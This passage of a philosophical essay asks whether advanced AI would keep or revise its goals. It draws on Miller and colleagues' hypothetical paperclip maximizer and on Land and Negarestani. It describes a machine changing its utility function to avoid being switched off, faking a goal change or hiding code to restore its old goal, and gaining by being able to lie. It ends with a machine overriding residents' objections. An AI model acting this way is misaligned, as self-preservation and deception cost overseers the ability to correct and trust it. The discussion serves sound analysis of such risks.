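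### Changing a goal to win trust

A machine could also change its goals without being persuaded that they were wrong. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical paperclip maximizer that is about as intelligent as a person and expects its programmers to switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would realise that it might break the promise once it no longer feared them. Instead it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and what the programmers want.

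This change can make sense by the machine's original standard. Suppose the machine has a 10 per cent chance of surviving with its old goal, and would make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips if it survived. With the mixed goal, it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving and would make 500 tonnes. The change raises the expected output from 100 tonnes to 450. Later in the story, the machine becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but doing so would no longer serve its goal.

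This is more reassuring than a promise, because the new goal outlasts the threat that produced it. But the machine never concludes that paperclips are pointless. It changes because people can switch it off. Miller and colleagues give three conditions that probably cover most such cases:

- The machine expects the change to serve its old goal better.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Those agents can at least partly observe its goals.

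A machine far more powerful than any other agent would have no reason of this kind to change its goals. But Miller and colleagues allow that it might expect to meet rivals elsewhere in the universe and treat life on Earth well to make a good impression on them.

The same incentives favour deception. The machine would serve its old goal even better by convincing others that it had changed its goal without actually doing so. It could also really change its goal but hide code that would later restore the old one. Other agents would look for such tricks, which would give the machine a reason to make its goals easier to verify.

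Such a system also would not necessarily make itself honest. Suppose it defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If an attacker knows the castle is weak, he destroys it and the system loses 10. If he knows it is strong, he leaves and the system loses nothing. If he can't tell, he raids the fields and the system loses 2. A system that can't lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so its silence reveals weakness, and it loses 5 on average. A system that everyone knows might lie loses only 2, because the attacker learns nothing from what it says and raids the fields.

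A series of goal changes can leave a machine with a goal it would have rejected at the start. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to both products. A powerful machine whose goal is to make thumbtacks and get rid of paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose fighting would leave 40 tonnes of each product, while joining would mean 200 tonnes of thumbtacks and no paperclips. By their shared goal, fighting scores 40 and joining scores 100, so they join. The former paperclip maximizer agreed to both changes, and its goal now includes getting rid of paperclips.

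It could have protected itself by refusing any later change that was worse by the standard of its original goal, but its allies would then have trusted it less. A machine that revised its goals by reasoning could have a similar problem. It might start out valuing human welfare and end up indifferent to it, even if each revision seemed justified by the standards it held at the time.

### Reasons that favour the reasoner

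Human history offers little assurance that revisions will favour whoever is most at risk. In 427 BC, according to the Greek historian Thucydides, the Athenian assembly voted to kill all the men of Mytilene, a city that had rebelled, and to enslave the women and children. The assembly debated again the next day and narrowly reversed the decision, and a ship with the new orders arrived just in time. The Athenians revised a terrible plan after hearing reasons, but Diodotus, who argued against the killing, appealed to their interests. He said rebels would never surrender if they expected to die anyway.

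Eleven years later, the Athenians demanded the submission of Melos, an island that wanted to stay neutral. Their envoys told the Melians that justice was a question only between parties of equal power. The two sides argued at length, and the Melians still refused. The Athenians besieged the city, killed the men and sold the women and children into slavery. The Athenians were sapient in Brandom's sense, because they could state their reasons and answer objections.

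Kant would say that the Athenians reasoned badly because they treated the Melians as mere obstacles. If he is right, skilled speakers can make this mistake even when their victims are there to point it out. A more capable machine might be less likely to make it, but the Athenians were already good at following arguments. On Hume's view, they may not have made a mistake in reasoning. The Athenians' remark about equal power also fits Miller and colleagues' analysis, in which a dominant machine has no strategic reason to adjust its goals for anyone else.

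### Who counts as a participant?

The Athenians treated the Melians as people who could argue, but a system that reasons about its goals might not treat humans that way. In 1854, the California Supreme Court overturned a white man's conviction for murdering a Chinese miner because it rested on the testimony of Chinese witnesses. The judges reasoned that state law barred such witnesses from testifying against a white person, even though they were plainly capable of speaking for themselves.

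On Brandom's account, a speaker's standing depends on how others treat her, so a community of machines could exclude humans. Negarestani's thought experiment shows how such a community might form. As Le explains, an infant AI called Kanzi learns to reason by talking to two automata, Sue and Matata, which are already sapient. They contradict Kanzi's first impressions, and it learns to distinguish how things seem from how they are, without needing a human to take part. Machines that learned this way might keep track of one another's commitments and treat human speech as people treat a parrot's squawks, perhaps as useful evidence but not as claims that deserve an answer.

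A defender of the hopeful argument can reply that the machines would need a reason to exclude people. Humans make claims, draw conclusions and correct their mistakes. If Kanzi was admitted because of these abilities, the machines should admit humans too, to be consistent. This is a good argument, but the California witnesses had an equally good one, and the state kept its restriction for almost two decades. People might not have that long to persuade a community of machines that controlled their food supply.

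Recognition would protect people only if the machine also accepted that their needs gave it reasons to act. Otherwise, it could answer every human question politely and learn from the exchange while giving no weight to what people want, much as a scientist might value a rival's criticism without caring whether the rival keeps his job.

### Land's opposite conclusion

The British philosopher Nick Land agrees with Negarestani that an advanced machine wouldn't keep a goal merely because people had given it that goal. But Land thinks the machine would replace it with the pursuit of more intelligence. Land influenced Negarestani's first book, *Cyclonopedia* (2008), but Le reads *Intelligence and Spirit* as an extended attack on Land, although Negarestani never names him. Le thinks Land has convincing answers to that attack.

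A system needs intelligence to achieve any goal, so Land argues that whoever wants the goal must want intelligence too. He concludes that every such system really wants intelligence, and that for this underlying drive "means are the end". In his view, a machine that understood itself would treat making paperclips as an excuse for self-improvement and put all its resources into that. Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes Land's post "Against Orthogonality", which cites Omohundro's drives in support. Land argues that even defenders of the orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from final goals, admit that advanced intelligence brings some values with it.

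Needing something as a means doesn't make it an end. Everyone who drives to see relatives needs fuel, but that doesn't show that people visit relatives in order to buy fuel. A paperclip maximizer has a reason to become more intelligent only as long as this leads to more paperclips. Land needs another reason to think that the machine would keep becoming more intelligent after that point.

Land makes a more direct argument with a variation on Gandhi's pill, in which the pill would greatly increase Gandhi's intelligence but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land thinks refusing it makes no sense, because people have nothing better than intelligence for judging what is right. But Gandhi could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first work out what would count as an improvement in his values. He could also trust his current intelligence without trusting every change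 a pill might make while increasing it.

Le also suggests that systems which don't improve themselves will probably die out. This prediction is about competition, so it doesn't depend on systems turning means into ends. Miller and colleagues consider a similar case, in which many machines with the same technology compete for scarce resources and any slight disadvantage is fatal. If the others give half the weight in their utility functions to winning allies and deterring enemies, a machine that gives 51 per cent gains an advantage. The others must match it, and this continues until almost nothing is left of their original goals. This supports Land's claim that competition can displace the goals that designers choose. But the survivors would have goals suited to survival, and would seek more intelligence only where it helped them survive. The machines might also agree to limit the competition,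 although each would have an incentive to cheat.

Land's example of a superior intelligence is Bitcoin. Its shared ledger records every transaction and excludes duplicate payments automatically, so nobody has to debate which payments are real. Le uses this to challenge Negarestani's claim that intelligence requires a community of speakers. But the ledger can show only that Ann's coins went to Ben, not whether Ben cheated her. People also have to agree on its rules. In 2017, a dispute over those rules led some users to start a separate currency.

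Each side accuses the other of sharing a mistake with Bostrom. Moynihan thinks Land and Bostrom both reduce intelligence to the pursuit of more of something, whether paperclips or intelligence itself. Le objects that Negarestani and Bostrom both separate intelligence from goals.

| Thinker | What a superintelligence would do with a paperclip goal | What this means for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Probably keep and protect it | They are in danger if they are in the way |
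| Negarestani | Question it and revise it for reasons | They are part of its history but can't hold it back |
| Land | Use it as a means to more intelligence | Superior forms of intelligence replace them |

Negarestani returned to the dispute in the text of a talk, Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025). He says that confronting Land forces a decision about what counts as philosophy, and defends his polemical tone by arguing that politeness towards a position immune to reasons is a form of complicity. This fits his view that only reasoning can assess or revise a goal. But an optimizer that never took part in such reasoning could still outcompete the machines that did, and nobody could stop it by showing that its position was incoherent.

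Negarestani's account of goals, even if right, doesn't guarantee that human interests will come first. In the e-flux essay, he describes the ultimate form of intelligence as neither benevolent nor malevolent. It recognises and pursues the good, but it must free itself from whatever or whoever produced it. A species that can recognise the good should help to bring it about, although this intelligence "won't be impeded by" that species. In *Reengineering Philosophy*, Negarestani and Mackay discuss past philosophers in a similar way. Negarestani says that we have to recognise our predecessors to judge them, but that recognising the past doesn't mean letting it hinder us.

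Negarestani's account does offer people some protection. He wants intelligent action to avoid damaging the social and environmental structures that support other activities. Following Sellars's reading of Plato, he also counts freedom and general welfare as good in themselves. But general welfare could include the welfare of a great many machines. Suppose one of these machines wanted the land under a town for a project that it considered better for everyone, itself included. If it recognised the residents as participants, it would listen to their objections and explain its decision. If their objections didn't persuade it, his account would give them no right to stay.
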